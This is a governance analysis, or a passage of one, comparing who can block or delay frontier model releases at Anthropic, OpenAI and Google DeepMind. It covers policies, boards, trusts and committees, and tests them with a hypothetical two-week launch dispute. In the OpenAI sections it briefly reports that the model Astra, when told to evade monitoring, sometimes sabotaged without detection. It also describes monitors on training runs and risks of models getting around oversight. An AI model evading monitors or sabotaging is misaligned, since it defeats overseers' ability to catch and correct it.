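Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case themselves. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

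Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Both depend on the threshold for automated research, so neither applies to a model that is dangerous only because it helps people make weapons. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. It can still pause in other circumstances, but that is up to whoever is deciding at the time, so a refusal depends much more on those people, and much less on a rule, than it did before the rewrite.

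### The procedure under version 3.4

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the RSO and the chief executive still decide, but the main document they approve is now the Risk Report, which covers many models at once. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the RSO then make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment.

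After they approve the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the LTBT, along with their decisions and the internal criticism. Under version 2, they had to send it before moving forward. The change removes a short period in which a director or trustee could have objected to a plan before it began.

If Anthropic releases a model between Risk Reports that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model, but the policy does not require the board or the trustees to approve it. For models used internally, the next Risk Report must explain how executives made decisions that no earlier report covered, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. The trustees may hear of such a model sooner, because Anthropic must brief them regularly on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses.

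The procedure changes when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much that comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the trustees withhold their approval, the executives cannot properly go ahead on the basis of marginal risk, even if the whole board approves.

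This is a real veto, but executives have some control over when it applies. The RSO interprets the policy, so he or she can judge whether the comparison with rivals played a "major" role. Executives can also defend a risky model without mentioning rivals, by arguing that its benefits to the world are large enough. The trustees approve a Risk Report rather than a particular release, so their veto is less useful if executives make the decision months before the next report.

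Anthropic gave the LTBT further powers in April 2026, with version 3.2. The trustees can now require a public or private outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The update also made the regular briefings compulsory. If a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, the trustees can also trigger a full outside review by finding that the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge its conclusions.

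The trustees can learn from an outside review whether the executives' reasoning is sound, but the review does not delay a model. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, but does not promise to wait for those comments.

### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The executives who apply a requirement can therefore propose weakening it, and the trustees can block the change only through the directors they have elected.

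In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard, part of a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), defines which kinds of thieves the company must be able to keep out. The previous version did not require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for, or under pressure from, a foreign state. The new version also dropped the requirement for all other employees compromised by a state, and for all sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was involved. It took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

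Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen if someone bypassed the safeguards than if someone stole the model. It added that few employees would be able to steal it. The argument has some force, but a single thief could publish the model and give many people an unprotected copy. The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the standard in order to meet it, although the narrower standard was certainly easier to meet.

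Version 3.4 covers insiders again, mostly as an issue for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers guard against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

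In a smaller example from 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2 extended the deadline to six months because, Anthropic said, three months had encouraged hurried testing. Anthropic disclosed the lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk. But nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether it should change its testing or its deadline.

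Staff can also object by reporting a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, they must also be able to send it to a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports and must hear promptly of any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk. Reporting helps more when executives break the policy than when they use the discretion it gives them.

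### How the trust chooses directors

The LTBT's veto over marginal-risk arguments and its powers over outside review come from the RSP, so the board could remove them. The trust's power to elect and remove a majority of the directors is more secure, because it comes from the only Class T share, which has no expiry date.

The trust has five seats, four of them filled in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Trustees serve one-year terms.

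*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed account of the board before the share offering. In early October, the board had seven seats. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The LTBT could fill the other four seats. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them. Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth in May, and the trustees had not replaced him.

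The trust's majority therefore existed only on paper. Three of the six sitting directors came from the trust, and the chief executive could break ties. If the trust's directors had moved to stop a release and the other three had opposed them, the motion would have failed even without the tie-break, since a tied motion does not pass.

The tie-break matters more when the board's approval is required, as it is for a marginal-risk argument. A tied vote would normally mean that the board had not approved the report. With the tie-break, the chief executive could use his extra vote to approve a Risk Report he had already signed, unless his part in it counted as a conflict of interest, in which case he would not have had that vote. The report would then need only the LTBT's separate approval. loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate again before the offering closed, so the tie-break may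 since have been removed.

The certificate also requires Anthropic to notify the LTBT before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene. The notice requirement protects the trustees against a sale of the company or its technology without their knowledge, but an ordinary product release is not such a transfer.

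The trust agreement, which governs the trustees, was not public when loops wrote. Neither was a voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed, which might restrict whom it can elect. Outsiders could learn from the certificate how many seats the trust had, but not how freely it could fill them.

### What the share offering changed

Anthropic completed its first public sale of shares on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with regulators in October, set out five classes of stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the same structure three days before the sale closed.

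| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share on general matters, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
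| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The 50.1% does not give the founders control of the whole board, because the Class F and Class T shares count in different votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders can elect every director whom the trust does not choose and can decide general shareholder resolutions, but they cannot use the Class F share to elect the trust's directors.

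A company with seven members holds the founders' share and votes it as a majority of them chooses. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four members can therefore control the vote. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, and the two co-founders who have served as RSO, Kaplan and McCandlish. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

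According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with roughly a third of the board up for election each year. That would slow down anyone trying to take over Anthropic, but it could also slow down the trustees unless they keep their power to remove directors between elections.

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold seats that belong to the LTBT, so the committee could help the trustees. But version 3.4 of the RSP gives it no part in approving a model, and its influence depends on what the full board does with its advice. Because the LTBT controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on that committee.

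The offering also changed who is likely to be able to overrule the trust. In 2023, Morley and colleagues wrote that, besides the supermajority vote of stockholders, the trustees could amend the arrangement by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. The founders already had a special role in at least one way of changing the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on the 2024 certificate, quotes a provision that required, among other things, the consent of a majority of the founders' voting common stock and of the earliest preferred stock.

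By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the certificate that let other stockholders override the LTBT without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Later that month, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. The employees' votes presumably come from their Class E stock, which exists for voting on a few specified matters.

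Fried and Reiter expected investors to hold the "kill switch". If Mowshowitz is right, the founders largely control it, and they include the chief executive, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

Employees who thought a model dangerous could refuse to join the founders in a vote against trustees who wanted to delay it. They might also side with the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. Either way, the trust is safer with their consent required than if four founders could abolish it by themselves.

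### Is the trust powerless?

Critics usually argue that the LTBT can do nothing that stockholders strongly oppose. One part of this criticism has weakened. Critics had worried that some large, long-standing stockholders might use a provision letting them enforce the trust agreement to control the trustees. The commentary *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports an independent opinion that this provision is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules, though the commentary had not verified this.

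The new share classes further weaken the charge against the trust, because they make it very hard for outside investors to vote it out of existence. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders while the Class F share exists. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse the company more money.

The charge is stronger against the founders. They run the company, elect the remaining directors, and can apparently overrule the trust if employees join them. The trustees have also been slow to use the power they have. They left Kreps's seat empty for at least four months, although filling it would have given their directors a majority. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had made the same complaint after an earlier director left.

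The trust can remove directors who ignore safety and elect others without asking investors. It can also refuse to approve a marginal-risk argument. But the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI, so on most questions about a model they can only advise or work through the board.

It is less certain that the trustees would know when to act. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' experience partly supports this. They know a great deal about public health, national security, economics and physics, but none of them made a career of testing AI models for dangerous abilities. They can hire or consult people who have, including through their formal power to order an outside review, but they must first notice that the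 executives' account needs checking.

### The two-week case at Anthropic

In the two-week case, the red team has only begun to attack the filter. Under version 2, the executives could not have approved a general release, because the ASL-3 standard required the safeguards to pass intensive red-teaming first. They could still have offered the model to a few trusted customers if they controlled access and monitored use. The sales staff would have had something to show, and no director or trustee would have needed to intervene.

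Under version 3.4, Anthropic still plans to keep its filters at least as strong as the original ones and to keep testing them. Releasing a model with a barely tested filter would be hard to reconcile with that plan. But the policy allows the company to depart from its described practices if it tracks and reports the departure, generally in its next Risk Report. The chief executive and the RSO could therefore approve the release by arguing that its benefits justify the remaining risk. The quickest way to stop the release would be for the RSO to refuse approval.

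If both executives approve, the directors and trustees have the rest of the fourteen days. Suppose the board has not changed since early October and its three trust-elected directors want to wait. They would need a fourth vote. They might persuade Razavi or one of the Amodeis, or the trustees might fill the empty seat with someone who agreed with them. Filling the seat would be much less drastic than dismissing the chief executive, but the trustees would have only days to find a qualified person, get their consent and bring them to a meeting. They could also order an outside review, which would have to be finished within 30 days.

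If the executives instead justify the release by arguing that the rival will soon offer the same dangerous help anyway, the board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report that makes the argument. Trustees who wanted six more weeks could withhold their approval, without needing to find a director or win a board vote. An executive trying to meet the rival's launch date would therefore have good reason to leave the rival out of the report.

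## Who can say no at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy calls for one executive to approve a model, while Anthropic's calls for two. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises OpenAI's executive, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board can overrule the decision. OpenAI created the SAG through its Preparedness Framework and could abolish it by rewriting the framework. The SSC is harder to remove because its powers also rest on agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025.

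### From test results to a decision

OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to every frontier model it plans to release. The framework also covers AI agents meant only for OpenAI's own staff, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems, and existing models, if a change in how people can use them makes the last review outdated. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would be such a change. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides.

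The SAG also approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. But it can only recommend whether to release a model.

When the SAG judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it considers how reliable the tests were as well as the scores. If it finds that the model has crossed one, it reviews a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains.

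The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. So if the SAG thought a general release was too dangerous, it would be expected to consider a limited release before recommending against any release.

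The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them", so in practice Sam Altman or someone he picks. This person decides whether to release the model and may accept whatever risk remains. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model at the High level without sufficient safeguards, but the same person has the final say on whether they are sufficient. A chief executive who disagreed with the SAG could therefore release the model and still claim to have followed the framework.

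### An advisory group chosen by the person it advises

OpenAI Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. Altman could therefore decline to renew the term of a member who kept recommending delay.

The framework has no voting rule. The SAG chair, whom leadership chose, makes any final decision the group needs and so can settle a disagreement among the other members. The chair does not have to report dissenting views. OpenAI promises to document the reports the SAG receives, along with the SAG's decisions and its reasons for them. Employees can request a summary, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who thinks someone has broken the framework can use the company's general procedure for raising concerns.

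The SAG has a fast track for emergencies, in which it handles a report urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. But leadership can decide without the SAG even when there is no emergency.

The SAG therefore has influence mainly through its written advice. An executive who overrides that advice leaves a record that the SSC can demand and employees can ask about. This is a weaker check than Anthropic's requirement that its Responsible Scaling Officer give approval.

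### When a rival releases a dangerous model

If OpenAI weakens its safeguards in response to a rival's poorly protected model, it must announce the change and share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival. As with any other release, the SAG makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides, and nobody else has to agree. At Anthropic, a decision that relied heavily on such a comparison would also need the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

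Rivals' models also affect ordinary reviews, because the SAG considers the risk they already create when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's dangerous model could therefore make those safeguards look adequate without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, and OpenAI has to announce only a formal change.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI (2023) issued the first version of the framework in December 2023, a month after its board had dismissed and reinstated Altman. The basic order of authority has not changed since then. The SAG advises, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The provision that lets leadership act without the SAG also dates from the first version. The April 2025 rewrite changed much of the rest of the framework.

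| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the SAG | Leadership, after consulting the board | Leadership |
| Informing the board | Monthly reports, plus a copy of each case the SAG sends to leadership | SSC can review decisions and demand reports |
| Running the tests | Preparedness team | No team named |
| Testing during training | At least whenever effective computing power more than doubles | At a chosen point, if forecasts suggest a severe risk |
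| Releasing a model at the High level | Safeguards must lower its risk score to Medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and it is available |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | Lower priority |

The changes to what the board receives matter most for its ability to refuse. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to send directors the relevant documents without being asked. The 2025 version leaves out that promise and the monthly reports. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can still demand any information it wants, but it must first know that the information exists. OpenAI may well brief the committee more fully than the framework requires.

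The release rule also came to depend more on judgement. Under the 2023 version, staff tested a model for dangerous abilities, added safeguards, and ran the tests again. If the score had fallen to Medium, OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI later called this approach flawed. One weakness is that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score low on such a test and still help someone who has learned to get past the refusals. Under the 2025 version, staff must instead assess each safeguard separately.

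OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the result as a stronger requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agreed that the new structure was more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it also pointed out that the framework does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The old rule relied on a poor measurement but gave the SAG a score to cite, whereas the SAG must now persuade the chief executive that its judgement is better than his.

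The rewrite made the framework stricter in one respect. Under the 2023 version, a model could reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in all software. The 2025 version requires this only for many well-defended critical systems. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level because the model could attack many such systems, so Astra might not have met the 2023 version of that test.

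The missing reference to the Preparedness team became more significant in 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Under the 2023 version, disbanding it would have left nobody assigned to the tests and monthly reports. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can give this work to other staff without changing the framework.

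### Astra and the missing standard

When OpenAI rewrote the framework in 2025, it had no model at the Critical level. It left the safeguards for that level unspecified and expected to update the framework before any model got there.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, but it had not done so by 1 September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Not For Private Gain noted that month that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, and criticised the company for improvising safeguards when it needed them. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training.

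OpenAI did slow down, and did not restart its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August. But the framework's halt on developing a Critical model lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI can end the halt by deciding for itself what is adequate. If OpenAI had written the standard beforehand, it would have been harder to fit to a model the company already wanted to release.

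The announcements of 18 August and 1 September also leave out who made the decisions. Both use only "we" and mention neither the SAG nor the SSC, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the SAG recommended the release, whether Altman followed its advice, or whether the SSC reviewed the decision beforehand.

OpenAI has given some staff a way to stop training directly. Since August 2026, automated monitors have watched reinforcement learning runs and tests in which a capable model uses tools. If the monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The default is therefore to pause, whereas the SAG has to persuade an executive to stop a release.

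The power applies only to what a model is doing at that moment, not to whether anyone should train or release it. It also depends on the monitors detecting a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught.

The same document mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. Staff presumably cannot use such a model until it passes, which would fill a gap in the 2025 framework. However, OpenAI does not explain who decides whether a model has passed.

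### The history of the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the SSC in May 2024 and made Altman a member, alongside board chair Bret Taylor and two other directors. Altman was therefore helping to oversee decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety practices.

In September 2024, Altman left the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and it became an independent committee of the board. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said it would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release.

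The 2025 framework divides these powers slightly differently. The SSC can review leadership's decisions and demand information, while the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with its own board. The SSC remained a committee of the nonprofit's board. The framework still does not reflect the restructuring. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework describes OpenAI as having a single board and does not mention that the SSC itself can now order the company to reduce a risk.

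### What the attorneys general secured

The commitments OpenAI made in order to restructure are in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general and a statement of no objection from Delaware's. Not For Private Gain has set out the terms paragraph by paragraph.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair can sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, though the chair can observe the company's board meetings. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

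When deciding on safety, members of the company's board may consider only the mission. This rule covers Altman because he is a director. But the Preparedness Framework lets him delegate the release decision, and it is less clear that the rule would bind a delegate who was not a director.

Other terms make it harder for the company to escape the nonprofit's control. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell or merge material assets, or create new stock that can elect directors. The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission, or any cut to the rights of its special shares. The attorneys general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

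This makes the SSC better protected than Anthropic's LTBT in one respect. Anthropic's board could remove the trust's veto over marginal-risk arguments by rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy. If OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework, it would still be bound by its commitments to state officials about the SSC. This protection depends on the officials' willingness to enforce it, and their regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders are private.

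OpenAI also agreed that by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named one. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who became directors in July, had joined both boards. Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who was not also a director of the company the nonprofit oversees.

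The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the same time as the new director, and it had not appeared by September either. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the SSC has used its powers and whether those powers would survive an IPO, which OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

### An approval right with unpublished terms

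OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right or the nonprofit board's resolution setting out the committee's authority. It also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain presumed that the contractual right was still in place but could not confirm it.

The SSC's power may depend on how the contract is worded. If the company needs the committee's approval before every major release, it must wait until the committee agrees, and the SSC shares in the decision. If the committee can withhold approval only after choosing to review a release, it must find out about the release in time. The public descriptions fit either arrangement. Kolter's May 2026 testimony in a lawsuit is some evidence that the committee reviews models before release, since he referred to its "final review" while describing delays it had caused.

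The SSC's power over training is even less clear. The agreements give it oversight of model development, and its power to require "risk mitigations" could reasonably include pausing a training run. But halting a release is the only use of that power they specifically mention. If OpenAI had decided not to pause its training in August 2026, the committee might have had to argue over whether the agreements let it require a pause before it could address the danger.

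The OpenAI Foundation sits above the committee and can remove the company's directors. But nearly every member of the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board, so the directors it could remove are mostly its own board members.

### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But violating the newer framework can lead to penalties under California law, so it matters how much of the older procedure OpenAI carried over.

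The Frontier Governance Framework carries over little of the SAG's role. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes a justification for accepting a model's risks, "informed by" recommendations from the SAG and outside experts where these are available and appropriate. The document does not name anyone who must approve this justification. For "additional detail" about who governs deployment, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on the roles of the SAG, leadership and the SSC. If OpenAI ignored the procedure in that appendix, a regulator might struggle to show that the company had broken the law, because the Frontier Governance Framework includes the procedure only by cross-reference.

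The Frontier Governance Framework also gives less attention to internal use. The Preparedness Framework covers powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and it requires protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High level in cybersecurity. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. The breach of Hugging Face showed that this risk matters, but a new model could create other dangers inside the company, such as an employee misusing it.

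Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. That fairly describes the procedure, but the newer framework covers a wider range of harms. It applies to incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. It also covers the manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, although the company calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

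The process for changing the two documents also differs. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. Several bodies and executives, including the SAG, can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. Material changes go to the SSC "for oversight", which may not mean that the committee has to approve them. OpenAI must publish its reasons for these changes within 30 days.

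Those changes also go to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that is legally responsible for OpenAI's models in the European Union. Its directors oversee the risks for European purposes. The framework does not specify whether they could refuse a release in Europe that Altman and the SSC had accepted.

### The two-week case at OpenAI

In the two-week case, OpenAI cannot rule out that the model has reached the High level in biology. The SAG could ask for a laboratory study, but it would probably not finish before the rival's launch. OpenAI has treated earlier models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, so the SAG would probably treat this model as High and move on to assessing its safeguards.

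The Safeguards Report would contain little evidence that the filter works, because the red team has only just started attacking it. The SAG could ask for more testing, which would in effect give the safety staff the six weeks they want. It might instead recommend offering the model to a few vetted customers, since OpenAI accepts restricted access as a safeguard and wants the SAG to avoid unnecessary disruption. If the members disagreed, the chair would choose.

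Altman could still approve a general release without anyone else's signature. He would have to conclude that a barely tested filter sufficiently minimizes the risk, which would be hard to defend if the SAG had written the opposite. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer could stop the same release by refusing to sign.

Staff could keep using the model in the meantime, because reaching the High level in biology requires tighter security during development but does not restrict internal use. The unmonitored training runs would be a bigger problem, because OpenAI has required monitoring since August 2026 whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, undergoes reinforcement learning that involves tools. If the new model were that capable, engineers would have to monitor those runs or stop them, whatever Altman decided about the release. However, that requirement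 comes from a company announcement, not from the Preparedness Framework or the agreements with the attorneys general.

The SSC's role would depend on its unpublished contract. If the company needs the committee's approval, Kolter and his colleagues could delay the launch by withholding approval until the red team had finished. If they have to intervene on their own initiative, they would need to learn of the disagreement, obtain the reports and agree on an order within fourteen days. They are part-time directors with no known staff of their own for this work.

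A written recommendation from the SAG to wait six weeks would make that far easier, because the committee could adopt the advice without forming its own view of the tests. A chief executive determined to launch would therefore be better off if the SAG never wrote one, and the framework allows him to decide without it. The committee could still ask why the SAG's advice was missing.

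## Who can say no at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, allows the public release of a model that has reached a capability threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The document does not say who performs that function, and it names no council, committee or executive.

### What needs approval

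Google's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. So far it has set these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models that might evade human oversight.

When tests or expert judgement suggest that a model is nearing a severe-harm threshold, staff analyse the danger and write a response plan. They build safeguards, try to break them, and assess the remaining risk. If the model has reached a severe-harm threshold, they also write a safety case. The unnamed governance function then decides whether the release can go ahead. If a model has reached no threshold, Google treats its risk as acceptable without a decision from the governance function. The framework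 also does not say who judges whether a model has reached a threshold, even though that judgement determines whether the governance function has a decision to make.

For models that could help with weapons or hacking, the approval requirement covers only external release. Staff can use such a model, and engineers can train it further, as long as Google considers it adequately protected against theft. Google may decide this solely because its security matches what other companies apply to similar models. For models that could speed up AI research or evade oversight, the requirement also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating research or building Google's own security systems. The requirement never covers further training, whereas OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at its Critical level.

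Google promises a full assessment of a new model's dangerous abilities before its first external release, but not before its first internal use. It does run lighter checks on versions of a model as rounds of training finish. If those checks missed a dangerous ability, staff could use the model for high-risk work before anyone had established that the work needed approval.

The governance function may also consider whether a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. If so, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. In that case, Google's framework requires neither the extra approvals that Anthropic's requires nor the public announcement that OpenAI's requires.

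### How the councils' names came and went

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) did not name a decision-making body, but it was fairly clear about what would happen if a model neared a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Google would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to make sure the model did not cross the threshold without them. Staff who wanted a delay could cite this rule.

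Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) was the first version to name governance bodies. When a model set off an alert, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. The framework gave as examples the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. That wording let Google choose which council would see a given plan, or send it to a different body. Version 2.0 also made a hold on deployment or development something that a response plan "may involve".

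Seven months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the councils' names, the approval of response plans and the reference to a hold. Approving response plans had been the only point at which a council had to act while a model might still be in training. But version 3.0 was stricter about when a governance body had to accept the safety case. Version 2.0 had required this only before a model became generally available. The new version required it before any external deployment, and before large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

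Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers a dangerous project run by a handful of engineers. It also added a three-sentence section on governance, in which Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, considers the new version an improvement overall, mainly because of the lower thresholds and better security. But it objects that the governance section leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

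### The councils and the launch forum

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, is more specific than the framework. It says that new models go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". This is the clearest public statement of who decides, although the report does not explain who sits on the forum or how the forum settles disagreements.

| Body | Known leaders or members | Remit | Power |
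|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum (Google DeepMind) | Not stated | Model launches | Decides on releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | Chairs: Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Research, projects and collaborations | Advises; could approve response plans under version 2.0 |
| AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | Chair: Shane Legg | Extreme risks from future AGI | Advises; could approve response plans under version 2.0 |
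| Trust & Compliance Council (Google) | Not stated | Not stated | Could approve response plans under version 2.0 |
| AGI Futures Council (Google and Alphabet) | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term benefits and risks of AGI | Advises |

The chairs' names come from Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* as it stood in March 2026. Ibrahim was chief operating officer, King was vice president for responsibility, and Legg is a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. The page describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as evaluating work against Google's AI Principles and "advising and partnering with" the teams doing that work. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise described Legg's council as making recommendations.

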